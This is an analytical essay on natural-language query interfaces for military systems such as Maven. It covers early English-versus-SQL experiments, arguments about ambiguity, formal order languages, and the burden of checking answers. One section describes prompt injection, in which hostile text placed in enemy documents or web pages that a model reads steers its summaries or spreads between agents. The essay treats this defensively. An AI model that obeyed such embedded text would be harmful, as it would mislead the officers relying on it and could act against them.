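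A team at New York University, working with IBM, tested the communication claim more than forty years ago by comparing SQL with a prototype that translated English questions into SQL. Both gave access to the same database of business-school alumni and their donations.

In *Natural Language for Database Queries*, Vassiliou, Jarke and colleagues (1983) reported a laboratory experiment with 61 students who had little or no computing experience. All of them spent two hours learning about the alumni data they would query. Then 34 students had three and a half hours of training in a system that accepted queries in English, including its restrictions, 17 had the same amount of training in SQL, and ten had only a ten-minute introduction to the English system. Everyone then wrote queries on paper for 15 problems, such as listing the alumni in California whose last names begin with S.

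The two trained groups' test scores did not differ significantly. Examiners judged 45 per cent of the English queries and 53 per cent of the SQL queries correct apart from minor slips. English queries averaged 21 words against 34 for SQL, and students wrote them faster. The group without language training got 5 per cent right. Its members tended to describe a procedure, telling the system to fetch identity numbers from one table and match them with names in another, and the prototype couldn't accept such queries.

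Those untrained students would almost certainly do much better today, because a current language model can turn most such instructions into a query. This supports the communication claim, since language models have largely removed the need to learn which English sentences a machine will accept.

The evidence on speed was mixed. Vassiliou and colleagues cite another laboratory experiment, by Small and Weldon, in which novices using a simulated system formulated queries faster in SQL than in English. The advantage appeared only among participants who had used English first, so practice with the problems may explain part of it.

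*A Field Evaluation of Natural Language for Data Retrieval* (Jarke, Turner and colleagues, 1983) compared English and SQL on real work. Deans and faculty who wanted information about alumni normally asked an associate director, who might have to call a representative elsewhere in the university to run batch reports. A natural-language interface could in principle have replaced this chain. But the deans and development officers had neither the time nor the patience to take part, so the researchers hired eight people to take their requests, query the database and bring back answers. Half began with English and half with SQL, and they swapped after about six weeks. Over the two periods they worked on 87 tasks and submitted 1,081 queries.

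Participants produced an essentially correct solution for 44 per cent of the tasks in SQL and 17 per cent in English. The English prototype had serious bugs during the first period, so the second period is a fairer comparison. In that period they solved 50 per cent in SQL and 30 per cent in English. English queries were about a third as long as SQL queries, but participants needed around 50 per cent more of them for each task. A task took 120 minutes in English and 108 minutes in SQL.

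All eight said they preferred SQL. They explained that it behaved consistently, while a small rewording could break an English query that had worked. When an English query failed, they couldn't tell why or what to do about it. They did find complex queries easier to formulate in English.

The gap between the languages was much wider in real work than on paper. The table gives the share of individual queries that were essentially correct, all graded on the same scheme.

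| Test | English | SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Paper test of the eight before the field study | 71% | 67% |
| Paper test of the trained students | 45% | 53% |
| Real requests in the field study | 22% | 46% |

Jarke and colleagues warn against comparing these figures too directly, because the methods and people differed between studies. Still, the eight people in the field study had done slightly better in English than in SQL when tested on paper, but did less than half as well in English once they were handling real requests. Jarke and colleagues attribute the drop to the complexity of real work and to generous grading in laboratory experiments. Accuracy on a set of test questions may likewise overstate how well a military interface would serve a working staff.

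The field study is weak evidence about the size of any difference today. It had only eight participants, one of whom produced more than half of the successes in English. They worked on printing terminals over noisy telephone lines, which hurt their results in both languages. Other English-language systems of the period seem to have done better. Vassiliou and colleagues cite a year-long trial in which a city planning department's system completed 65 per cent of 788 queries, but that report didn't explain how the researchers had trained the users or scored the results.

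Two of its observations probably still apply. First, the deans did not use the database even though they could type questions in English, so query syntax was not the only obstacle. A busy commander may also prefer to ask a staff officer, who will then type the question. Second, the most common cause of failure with SQL was the user's own mistake, such as a typing or syntax error, which the user could often find and fix, whereas with English it was functions the system lacked. Language models reject far fewer sentences than the prototype did, but when they misinterpret one, they may give a wrong answer without any warning, so the user has no reason to reword the question.

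### What officials and suppliers report about Maven

Most of the impressive figures that officials give for Maven don't measure the benefit of asking in ordinary language. Mazol said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, which is roughly the growth that CSIS had extrapolated from Palantir's claims. According to Mazol, people sign up once they "see the power of it", but some had little choice, because the U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (2026) orders commanders to activate their Maven licences and have key personnel do the same.

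Stanley said Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Harper, and officials told Terrill that the system handles about six million pages of text a day. These workload figures show that the military relies heavily on the software, but not how many of the strikes involved a typed question, or whether the people who typed one got a correct answer sooner than they would have by clicking.

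The closest thing to a productivity comparison comes from exercises the 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the Iraq war cell, which had more than 2,000. This suggests a very large saving in staff, even allowing for the difference between an exercise and a war. But it is poor evidence for natural-language interfaces. Palantir announced the partnership that brought Claude to classified networks only in November 2024, so a language model probably contributed little to the result.

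CSIS also repeats a claim that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Katrina Manson heard it from an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery and maps for the US government. For now, the figure amounts to an insider's impression, because CSIS doesn't explain how the official measured speed, what the baseline was, or how much of the gain came from typed questions rather than work the model does in the background.

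*Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Army has told its Command and General Staff College to put Maven in the core curriculum for mid-career officers. This requirement is little evidence either way on whether typing a question takes training, because officers also need to learn Maven's maps, targeting tools and data.

The statements about comprehension are even vaguer. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing "analytical rigor or judgment quality", but offers no measurement of either. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the geospatial agency, told Manson that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intent, but CSIS cites no test of whether those interpretations were right.

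Jensen and Tadross (2023), in *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning*, described an early trial with planners. Students at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting used Hermes, an experimental model that Scale AI had supplied with doctrine, open-source intelligence and academic writing on deterrence. They asked questions ranging from what a joint blockade is to how a particular country uses its diesel submarines. Jensen and Tadross concluded that Hermes helped the students understand the adversary and refine their courses of action. They also noted that such models struggled with distances and counting, which matters less when a database does the arithmetic.

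The Hermes team logged the students' questions and talked with them informally about their experiences. It did not report testing what the students had understood or comparing them with a group working without the model. Tadross was also a Scale AI employee. The trial shows that planners found things to ask, which gives some support to the communication claim, but it provides no evidence for or against the comprehension claim.

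A better test could use the design of the alumni study. Two staffs would work through real requests, one by typing questions and the other with filters and specialists, and then swap methods. Researchers would time each task from the commander's request to a usable answer, have people who know the records grade the answers against them, and quiz the commanders on what they understood. The US Air Force has run timed planning experiments with AI, but those involved drawing up courses of action, which can't be checked against a database in the same way.

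## The case that natural language is itself the bottleneck

In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army's research centre, Freestone (2026) argues that natural language is the "crucial bottleneck" for language models, and above all for agents, because it evolved for dealings between people and not for instructing machines. Supporters of these interfaces, by contrast, treat ordinary language as the easy part because operators already speak it. In Freestone's view, a query language may be inconvenient, but it is useful because writing in it forces people to state exactly what they want.

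### Language as a way to direct a receiver

The argument starts with animal communication. Freestone defines communication as a sender's attempt to command a receiver, and command as control of another's behaviour without direct force. Signalling takes time and energy, so natural selection favours it only when the sender gains something. Signals are more honest and clear the more the two parties' interests align. Bees rarely deceive their sisters about where to find pollen, because they are close relatives with a common interest. A threatened cat arches its back to look bigger than it is, because showing its true size could only harm it.

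Human language evolved somewhere between these cases. People use it with relatives, allies and rivals, both to inform and to mislead, so it never became fully explicit. It also saves effort by leaving a great deal to context. "She didn't like those and we all know why" makes sense to someone who was there and to almost nobody else. A programming language works differently, because the programmer has to supply in advance everything the program needs. Freestone compares four kinds of communication in this way:

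| | Complexity of messages | Ambiguity | What the receiver must already know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal signals | Low | High | Nothing extra |
| Everyday language | High | Always some | A great deal |
| Military communication | High | Reduced by training and set formats | Less, but still a common training and culture |
| Programming languages | High | Very little | Nothing beyond the program |

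The definition is very broad, and he accepts that it makes even gossip a kind of delayed command. But it suits a military interface, because typing "Which air-defence units have moved?" makes the software run a search. The evolutionary story is less useful because it may explain why language is ambiguous, but not how often the ambiguity produces a wrong answer. Only testing can show that, and a receiver with enough context might resolve nearly all of the ambiguity.

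Freestone finds better evidence in the history of computing. From the 1960s, many programmers hoped to make programming languages steadily more like English until anyone could write a program. They failed, and the critics Freestone cites blamed ambiguity most often, followed by dependence on context. He quotes John Pane and Brad Myers, who observed in 2001 that novices try to talk to a computer as they would to a person, although it "cannot infer from context or enter into a clarification dialog".

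### Five ways a sentence can mislead

Freestone uses five features of ordinary language to show what programming languages leave out. The features come from *The Language Instinct*, a popular book by the psychologist Steven Pinker, and all five appear in military questions and reports.

An ambiguous expression has several meanings. "Which platoons are in contact?" could mean "Which are fighting?" or "Which are answering their radios?" On American military radio, "repeat" is an order for the artillery to fire again, so someone who missed a message has to say "say again" instead.

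Missing logical steps are facts that a sentence leaves out and the reader supplies. An officer who reads "A Company and B Company have mortars and a brigade commander" will gather that each company has its own mortars but both answer to the same commander. The grammar is the same for the mortars and the commander, so software that counts either must get the difference from another source.

Co-reference is the use of different expressions for the same thing. A report might read, "The drone followed the frigate until it lost power." If "it" means the drone, a summary that lists the frigate as disabled is wrong.

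Pointing words such as "here", "now" and "the", which linguists call deixis, take their meaning from the situation. Freestone's examples of disastrously vague orders include the one that led to the charge of the Light Brigade in 1854, when the British commander told his cavalry to stop the enemy carrying away "the guns". From his hilltop he meant British guns that the Russians had captured, but the cavalry in the valley couldn't see those and charged a Russian battery instead. An operator who asks "What is moving towards us now?" likewise relies on the software to identify "us" correctly, and "now" may mean the time of the last report.

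Synonymy means that the same thing can be expressed in many ways. For example, "a soldier fired a Javelin missile at a tank" and "the tank came under fire from a soldier's Javelin" can describe the same attack. Readers recognize this easily, but software that finds the two sentences in separate reports may count two attacks.

Freestone classes missing steps and pointing words as problems of context and the other three as problems of ambiguity, though he accepts in a note that all five are probably problems of context. This concession matters because engineers can give a machine more context, even though they can't redesign English.

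### How armies already restrict language

Armies began restricting their language long before they had computers. They use call signs, phonetic alphabets and a standard vocabulary, and they give orders in fixed formats. SMEAC, a format NATO and American forces use, always covers situation, mission, execution, administration and logistics, and command and signal, in that order. A subordinate who knows the sequence can notice when the commander has left something out.

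The rules are stricter when a ground controller directs an aircraft to a target. In the NATO briefing printed in the US Marine Corps manual *Close Air Support*, the controller works through lettered lines, of which A to J are mandatory. The pilot must read back three of them, including the target's location, even if the entry is "None". Saying "None" aloud distinguishes a real negative from an omission. A database query may not make that distinction when a field is blank. American joint doctrine, in *JP 3-09.3*, has also required pilots to read back the target's elevation and location and any restrictions on the attack. Routine traffic has a lighter version of the read-back requirement. In an example from the allied radio manual *ACP 125(G)*, the sender says "READ BACK" before reporting that a convoy has arrived, so that the receiver will repeat the message.

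Read-back catches a misheard number, but a pilot can correctly read back the coordinates of the wrong building. A back brief tests more, because the subordinate explains the task in different words and the commander can hear whether they understood its purpose. The English paraphrases that LADDER printed for its users were a simple form of back brief.

These rules mostly govern orders and urgent messages, and do much less for the emails, patrol reports and assessments that staffs now ask language models to summarise. An essay on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional writing, argues that jargon and euphemism are creeping into daily military communication and distorting decisions. Even so, armies have worked hard to constrain how people speak, and the Australian Army Research Centre's *Are Large Language Models Safe for Military Use?* calls it ironic that they would now adopt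 "the least constrained software yet devised".

That complaint applies more to what operators type than to the underlying data. Much of the data still travels in fixed formats, and engineers are adding more of it. DefenseScoop's *Air Force Capstone tests AI joint integration for battle management* (2025) reports that one advance at a US Air Force experiment was getting Maven to accept J-series messages, a family of fixed-format military messages, from tactical command systems. A chat window on top of such data lets operators ask about it in their own words while the records keep their fixed format.

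### The search for a battle management language

Fixed order formats still leave room for free text, which older military simulators couldn't use. Exercises therefore needed trained experts, nicknamed "pucksters", to translate written orders into simulator commands. From the 1990s, researchers tried to replace this step with a battle management language, in which every order would have exactly one reading. Pullen's *C-BML History and Standards* traces the effort from a 1995 DARPA programme, whose language worked reasonably well but was too complex to appeal to soldiers. The team on a later US Army project hoped that people, simulators and future robots would all exchange orders in one language.

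German and American researchers then wrote a grammar for such orders. It calls for a verb, the unit giving the order, the unit carrying it out, what the action affects, where and when it starts, and why, in that sequence. Pullen gives this example, here without the reference label at its end:

```
pursue BtlC CavB En towards Z at now in order to destroy En
```

The unit BtlC orders the cavalry unit CavB to pursue the enemy towards point Z, starting now, in order to destroy them. Software can identify each element from its place in the sentence, and the designers can define "now" as the moment of the order. But an order that can be read only one way can still be incomplete. This one doesn't specify what the cavalry should do if the enemy turns away from Z, or how many casualties would be too many. A human subordinate would fill such gaps from training and knowledge of the commander. Schadd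 and colleagues, whom Freestone quotes, call the commander's unstated wishes "implicit intent".

The language got as far as successful demonstrations and a published standard. By 2009, a NATO group had used one version to connect command systems from six countries with simulators from five, although the setup for the final experiment didn't fully work until the last day. The officers who took part thought the approach deserved further development. A standards body approved the language in 2014. Pullen reports that many participants found the full version "objectionably cumbersome", so the standard includes a lighter one. Despite its size, the full version covered only manoeuvre warfare and standardised only how the information was packaged, leaving the grammar and the shared definitions of terms for a later phase.

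The successor, C2SIM, has a similar purpose. TNO's *C2SIM Specification* describes standards from 2020 for passing messages between command systems and simulators, with an extension for land operations. NETN's *Simulation Control* describes a lower-level language made up of small fixed tasks, such as changing a simulated aircraft's altitude. Machines can therefore exchange unambiguous orders, at least in exercises. But according to Freestone, no single language yet works both between people and between people and machines.

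This history supports his claim that gaining precision means losing range and convenience. It also counts against using a formal language instead, since specialists worked on one for about twenty years and many of their colleagues still found it too cumbersome. A language model might instead take over the pucksters' job. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes a proposed assistant for fleets with unmanned vessels that would turn a commander's free-form instructions into structured ones. But the pucksters were trained soldiers, who could recognise an order that made no military sense.

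### Instructions and data in one channel

Freestone's security argument is that a language model receives the user's instructions and the material it works on as text in the same prompt, whereas conventional software usually keeps them apart. If an operator asks for a summary of a report, wording in the report that resembles an instruction may influence what the model does. An adversary can exploit this without access to the operator's computer by getting text into a source that the model will later read. The operator may see a reply that looks normal but is slanted or leaves something out. Hostile text can also get into a model's training data.

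Armies are especially exposed to hostile instructions in the text a model reads, because their intelligence staffs deliberately collect what the enemy writes and says. False reports have long misled human analysts, but an analyst who reads a captured order doesn't start carrying it out, as a model might. The risk is greater with web pages, intercepted messages and free-text remarks than with database fields that can hold only a code or a time, which leave little room for hostile wording.

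Some of the experts Freestone consulted think developers will never fully remove this weakness, but he leaves the question open. He advises assuming that an adversary will sometimes succeed and using strict permissions to limit the damage. A model that can only read records may mislead an officer, while one that can also operate other systems may act on the hostile text directly. He would also prohibit agents from communicating with one another, because hostile text could spread between them.

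The danger is real, but it comes from the way developers build language models, not strictly from natural language, and it would remain if operators typed every question in a rigid format. Freestone writes that structured prompts make attacks harder without ruling them out, and he acknowledges that database software, which runs on formal languages, has suffered from a similar mixing of instructions and data. People also work in ordinary language, and they can usually tell their commander's instruction from one quoted in a document. If developers built a model that reliably did the same, the danger would shrink even though English remained ambiguous.

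### What better models change

Pane and Myers attributed the problem to computers that could not infer from context or ask questions. Language models can do both. Software can give them the operator's unit, position and earlier messages, so that "near here" has a definite meaning, and a model can ask whether "in contact" means fighting. An article on The Cove that imagines a digital assistant for a battlegroup commander asserts that natural-language agents can now handle "messy, ambiguous environments", and cites their use in medicine and finance. A later section covers how often models interpret ambiguous questions correctly. A model can ask a useful clarifying question only if it recognises the ambiguity, and busy staff won't want to answer many of them.

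Freestone recommends clarifying questions and back briefs as a "minimum safeguard", especially for agents that plan, schedule or analyse data. He accepts that they slow the work. They may also teach operators to write more precise questions, because people learn which details the system keeps asking for. He is less keen on compulsory prompt formats for ordinary users, because learning a strict enough format amounts to learning a programming language, and the interface loses its main attraction.

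A formal language doesn't guarantee that people express what they mean, either. The New York University students trained in SQL still got nearly half their queries wrong, although each valid query had only one meaning for the machine. An officer who writes a formal query has to decide what "within 50 km" should mean instead of leaving that to the model. That helps an officer who knows the database well. One who doesn't will usually explain the question in English to a specialist, who then has to interpret the same ambiguous sentence. The fair comparison is often between a model and a specialist, since few staff officers would write the query themselves.

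With database questions, the operator can also catch a misreading before the query runs if the software first shows the formal query or a paraphrase of it. This safeguard works much less well for summaries, because no formal query captures "what happened near the bridge last night". It also doesn't cover the reply, which has the same weaknesses as the question. "Battery 31 was near the bridge at 03:05" doesn't identify the bridge or the time zone, whereas a map symbol with a time stamp could show both.

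The paper's doubts about agents are more out of date than the rest of it. Although it came out in 2026, its most recent sources are from mid-2025. It describes agents as far too unreliable for consumers and advises that humans write the army's code. By the end of 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. But success with code is only partial evidence of how well agents would handle military orders, because programmers can test whether a program works, and no test can show an agent what a commander meant by "secure the bridge".

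Freestone writes that "while the models will improve, the medium (NL) will not". But people who have trained together communicate well in that same medium, so the limit also depends on the receiver. He partly grants this by predicting that a model that kept learning from its users would misunderstand them much less, though he wants the army to wait for safety measures before using one. He would still object to a machine that understood orders as well as a staff officer does, but his objection then is more about accountability than language. A person who lies or is careless may face punishment and shame, which he thinks helps keep human communication honest, and a machine faces neither.

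### When a question concerns a target

Freestone still encourages the army to use language models for summarising documents, translating, querying internal databases and office work, and wants personnel trained in how the systems fail. He would bar agents from issuing orders or interacting directly with command systems, except in simulations and tightly controlled tests. He would also require a person to approve any output that could lead to action outside the system, and he advises against generic or commercial models for sensitive work. Maven, where a commercial language model is part of an operational targeting system, goes well beyond what he recommends.

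He separates low stakes from high using the Australian Defence Force's scale of consequences, which has five grades: insignificant, minor, moderate, major and catastrophic. Insignificant and minor consequences count as low stakes, and the rest as high. He places querying and summarising on the low side because errors there do relatively little damage, "at least in terms of their first-order effects".

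That qualification is important. Suppose an officer asks what a building contains, and the interface wrongly replies that it is a barracks. The first-order effect is a false sentence on a screen. The result may be a bad label if the officer is tidying up a map, but if the officer is choosing targets, people may die, and the stakes can be as grave as in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which a later section examines. With Maven, fewer steps separate the answer from its consequences, because the operator can order a strike from the same screen.

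The same difficulty affects an agent that sorts information into important and unimportant. Freestone considers this use tolerable because he thinks the worst the agent can do is miss something important or promote something trivial. But in a headquarters under attack, missing something important could be catastrophic on the Defence Force's own scale. Questions about documents can also carry high stakes, because looking up whether the rules permit an attack is part of deciding to attack. Defence Connect's *From aye, aye to AI* warns that a model can give a yes-or-no answer about military doctrine without the officer having worked through the conditions behind it.

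The recommendation covers "non-operational tasks", so Freestone may not have meant it to include questions about targets. If so, his low-stakes category leaves out much of what Maven's users want to know. It would be more practical to grade a question by what the operator will do with the answer. An officer checking stocks of boots could accept the answer as given, but an officer checking a target would need to see the records and find a second source. Even this rule can fail if someone copies the answer to a routine question into a target file weeks later without its source and date.

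## The case that the bottleneck is checking answers

Another group of critics accepts that staff can now put questions to a machine in plain language and that it will usually interpret them correctly, but worries about checking the answers. A chat window makes asking almost effortless, but someone still has to open the records, look at the image or call the unit that sent the report to find out whether the answer is right. If staff ask far more questions but check about as many answers as before, unchecked answers accumulate in the headquarters' plans and files. Human-factors researchers (who study how people work with machines), specialists in the law of war and some former officials make versions of this argument.

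### The argument in steps

1. Some of the interface's answers are wrong but look the same as right ones.
2. Because asking is quick and takes no specialist, staff ask more questions.
3. Checking an answer means comparing it with something other than the system's own reply, and a chat window doesn't make that quicker.
4. The number of people who can do the checking doesn't grow with the number of questions.
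5. A growing share of answers therefore goes unchecked, and undetected errors increase unless the error rate falls fast enough to compensate.

A more accurate system can still leave more errors undetected if it produces more answers than people can check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intelligence section can check 20 answers a day. With its old tools it asks 20 questions, gets two wrong answers and catches both. With a chat window it asks 200 questions and gets ten wrong answers, so the error rate falls from 10 per cent to 5. It also gets about 170 more right answers than before, so it may well be better off. But if it checks 20 answers at random, it will catch one error on average and miss nine, and it will not know which of the unchecked answers are wrong.

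Published tests of text-to-query systems support the first of these steps. The second is plausible, but nobody has published how many questions Maven's users ask. The third is the most open to dispute, because designers can make checking quicker. On the fourth, a former US Navy intelligence officer argues in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) that seeing farther and striking faster greatly increase the information an armed force has to process.

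When specialists ran queries for officers, they also did some checking that went unrecognized. A specialist who ran queries every day might know that one radar's reports arrived late, or that a result of zero was implausible, and would mention it when passing on the answer. An officer who queries the system alone gets the answer sooner, but without these warnings.

Errors also spread when people build on them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* of April 2025 that when several decision-support systems contribute to one planning process, an error in one can cascade through the rest. Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*, described an intelligence analysis that a person had written using false claims from an AI model. The headline's claim about a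 near-war rests on a second-hand report, but the error's route is plausible because a reader who finds a claim under an analyst's name has little reason to suspect that a model supplied it.

### What Lewis and Feldstein told *Newsweek*

Larry Lewis has advised the US State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm and founded an AI centre at the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that it matters less whether a human or a machine decides than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In his experience, harm to civilians often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. He also said that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

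Lewis was talking mainly about assessing the effects of operations, which happens too late to stop a particular mistake but lets a force learn whether its tools are making things better or worse. Steven Feldstein, a former deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment, was more concerned with checks before a strike. He said operators have extremely little time to review the intelligence on a target. He also warned that when software does so much of the work of combining intelligence, a design flaw can have outsized effects. For instance, software that omits the code for long-range missiles may spoil every answer about air defence, rather than the single answer an analyst would spoil by forgetting it.

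Both men gave expert opinions about AI in targeting, and neither offered a measurement or separated typed questions from the rest of Maven. Some serving officers share part of the concern. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force credits AI with large gains in speed but argues that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation.

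### How a summary automates part of the work

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, which included a ten-level scale of automation for decisions. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. From level 7 up it acts by itself. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only when asked at level 8 and only if it decides to at level 9, while at level 10 it ignores the person.

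A chat window that only answers questions seems to belong at level 1, because it suggests no action. But the paper also divided a task into four stages, each of which software can automate to a different degree. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), a later study of how much information such systems should show people, uses the same division. Applied to the staff officer's question about air-defence units, the stages look like this:

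| Stage | What the software does in the example |
|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Picks out the records of hostile units with certain codes, within a certain distance |
| Analysing information | Turns the rows into "Three hostile air-defence units have moved" |
| Choosing a decision | Nothing, unless the officer asks what to do about them |
| Carrying out the action | Nothing, unless it can also task a drone or a weapon |

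The software has therefore done most of the first two stages, selecting and interpreting the information, before the officer reads anything. The officer still makes the whole decision, but bases it on the software's output.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Meaningful Human Command* that a system that only shows commanders a shared picture still influences what they think, and so perhaps what they decide. They add that this is true of any information a person reads. A human briefer also selects and interprets, so selection alone is not an argument against the software. To check a briefing, the officer needs to be able to find out what the briefer or the software left out.

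### Approving an answer without verifying it

Armed forces often respond to such worries by pointing out that a person approves every important step. Approving an answer means deciding to accept it, usually with the authority to do so. Verifying it means checking it against something other than the system's own claim that it is right. An officer who reads "Battery 31 is at this grid reference" and clicks "confirm" has approved the statement. To verify it, the officer could open the satellite image, check when the satellite took it, and find out whether another sensor detected the same thing.

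Verification and approval don't always go together. A junior analyst with no authority to approve a strike may verify the report behind it, and a commander may then approve the strike without checking anything personally. This can be reasonable if the commander knows that the analyst did the work. It becomes dangerous when the commander assumes that the analyst checked the report, while the analyst assumes that the software did.

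Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, discuss this problem as one of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. By that standard, pressing a button on a computer's prompt without understanding why doesn't count as control. The ICRC describes someone who launches an attack based solely on a system's output as "a human rubber stamp".

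Asking the model whether it is sure, or what its reasons are, doesn't verify its answer. A language model can invent a justification that fits what the user expects, and some research shows that such explanations make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. A log of approvals is also weak evidence of checking, since it may not record whether the officer opened the image before approving. Even if it did, the officer could have opened the image without looking at it carefully.

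By law, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and they remain responsible for that judgement. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, so a unit under fire may do less checking than a staff planning next week's strikes. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an armed force can't excuse poor checks by citing time pressure it created by choosing a faster method. It also argues that operators can't properly apply the law to an account of events they have no means of checking.

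Human Rights Watch, which co-founded a campaign against autonomous weapons, wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they have safeguards in place. The ICRC, which does not go that far, accepts that careful use of these systems could speed up analysis and reduce harm to civilians, but says users must cross-check the output against all other reasonably available intelligence and never rely on it alone. It also asks developers to show users how current the underlying data are and to let users challenge an output. It wants armed forces to practise "tactical patience", which means deliberately slowing down at some points to leave time for thought.

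### CSET's advice to commanders

Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) turned similar concerns into practical advice in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a report for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They favour using decision-support systems within limits.

Some of those limits concern scope, because a chatbot will attempt almost anything and operators are likely to push it beyond the tasks its developers tested. Early demonstrations featured a "battle buddy" that could identify enemy units, look up facts about a country, propose courses of action and send commands to a drone. Other limits come from the data. Commanders struggle to get accurate information even about their own forces, some enemies are good at deception, and a single sensor that reports constantly can crowd out data from the others.

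Probasco and colleagues also consider who can notice a mistake. A tool that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer may be unsuitable for a senior commander, who lacks the background to spot a missing indicator or an invented detail. This complicates the promise that anyone can query a database in plain language, because the people who gain most, those who don't know the database, are often the least able to tell when an answer is wrong.

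The report makes five recommendations, all about people and organisations:

- Commanders should authorise a system for a particular time, place and purpose, and be ready to withdraw it when conditions change. As an example, the report cites the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, which can fire by itself but which crews may switch to automatic only under strict conditions.
- Operators should train on the system's limits, and those involved in lethal decisions should pass an examination.
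- Units should renew their certification regularly, keep logs of how they use the system and share performance data with specialists.
- Units should have a responsible-AI officer, modelled on existing safety officers, who teaches colleagues about the risks and reports incidents to a higher authority.
- The military should keep a central, searchable record of incidents and consider making some of it public.

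In April 2025 the Pentagon was still developing its own procedure for recording such incidents. A record would help units avoid repeating one another's mistakes, but it would include only errors that somebody noticed, and operators may not notice when an answer omits one enemy battery.

Random checks would help fill that gap. A responsible-AI officer could draw 100 answers from the logs each month and have people who know the records check each one thoroughly. If five were wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between about 2 and 11 per cent. That range is wide, but the public knows even less about Maven's error rate now.

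### What the government tests and publishes

The Pentagon has an independent office for this kind of question, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). It oversees trials of weapons and military software under realistic conditions, and the law requires it to report every year. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has an entry for the Global Command and Control System – Joint, an older system for following operations, but none for Maven among its department-wide or Army programmes. This may be partly due to timing, since the report covers a year that ended before the Pentagon ordered Maven to become a program of record, so its absence from the next report would be more significant.

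The report says that extensive use of AI makes it more important to measure usability, workload, fatigue and frustration, and that surveys are often the only way to do so. Surveys can show whether operators find an interface tiring or confusing, but they are a poor way to learn whether operators catch wrong answers, because people can't report errors they missed. To measure that, testers would have to plant known errors and count how many the operators found.

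The office has also shrunk since May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut staff and drop work that he considered redundant or that the law didn't require. It had 173 programmes on its oversight list that month and removed 90 after the order, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The reasons included cancellations, mergers and decisions that oversight was no longer necessary. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in 2026 and relayed warnings that the loss of expertise made it more likely that troops would receive systems with undocumented shortcomings.

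Congress had also told the office to explain how the changes affected its testing. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the office had missed the deadline by May 2026. All this makes it less likely that outsiders will soon see an independent result, though it doesn't show that Maven works badly or that the Pentagon hasn't tested it privately.

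One round of testing isn't enough. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), considers it unrealistic to expect AI-enabled systems to stay in a fixed configuration, and recommends assessing the systems repeatedly, including after troops start using them. The ICRC wants developers to retest a system whenever a modification alters its function or effects. Maven has changed language models at least once in 2026, so by that standard it should have been retested with each new model.

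### Replies, and what would settle them

Supporters can point out that people also failed to check before these tools existed. In 2015 American forces bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, after what Madison and colleagues describe as inadequate intelligence, poor communication and a failure to identify the target. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard, and investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Crew members reported that the airliner was descending, although the ship's own data, which could have corrected them, showed it climbing.

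These cases show that an interface shouldn't have to be perfect, only better than the alternative. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* cites research in which automating the first two stages improved people's performance even when the automation was only about 70 per cent reliable. This result doesn't carry over directly to a chat window, because much depends on whether operators can still see the raw information. Researchers could compare the interface with the alternative by giving the same questions to staffs with and without it and counting the errors that reach the commander. They would need to count errors per day as well as per answer, since the argument is about volume.

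A stronger reply is that good design makes checking faster. If every statement in an answer linked to the record and image behind it, checking an answer might take five minutes instead of thirty. The intelligence section in the earlier example could then check 120 of its 200 answers instead of 20. This is easy to test by planting errors, timing the operators, and comparing how many errors they find with and without links. Links would probably help a lot when the summary misquotes a record but only a little when it omits one, because a battery left out of the summary has no link to click. Links also won't show that a record is out of date, as the records behind the strike on the school in Minab reportedly were.

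Software could also do some of the checking. Suppose a second system examines all 200 answers, flags eight of the ten wrong ones, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the right ones. That makes about 18 flagged answers, few enough for the section to check by hand, and leaves two undetected errors instead of nine. But if both systems tend to make the same mistakes, as the candidate answers did in Pham and colleagues' patent example, the second might flag only three of the ten and miss seven. Testers can measure this overlap if they have questions with known answers. A checker that uses data from a different sensor should be more useful than one that rereads the same rows.

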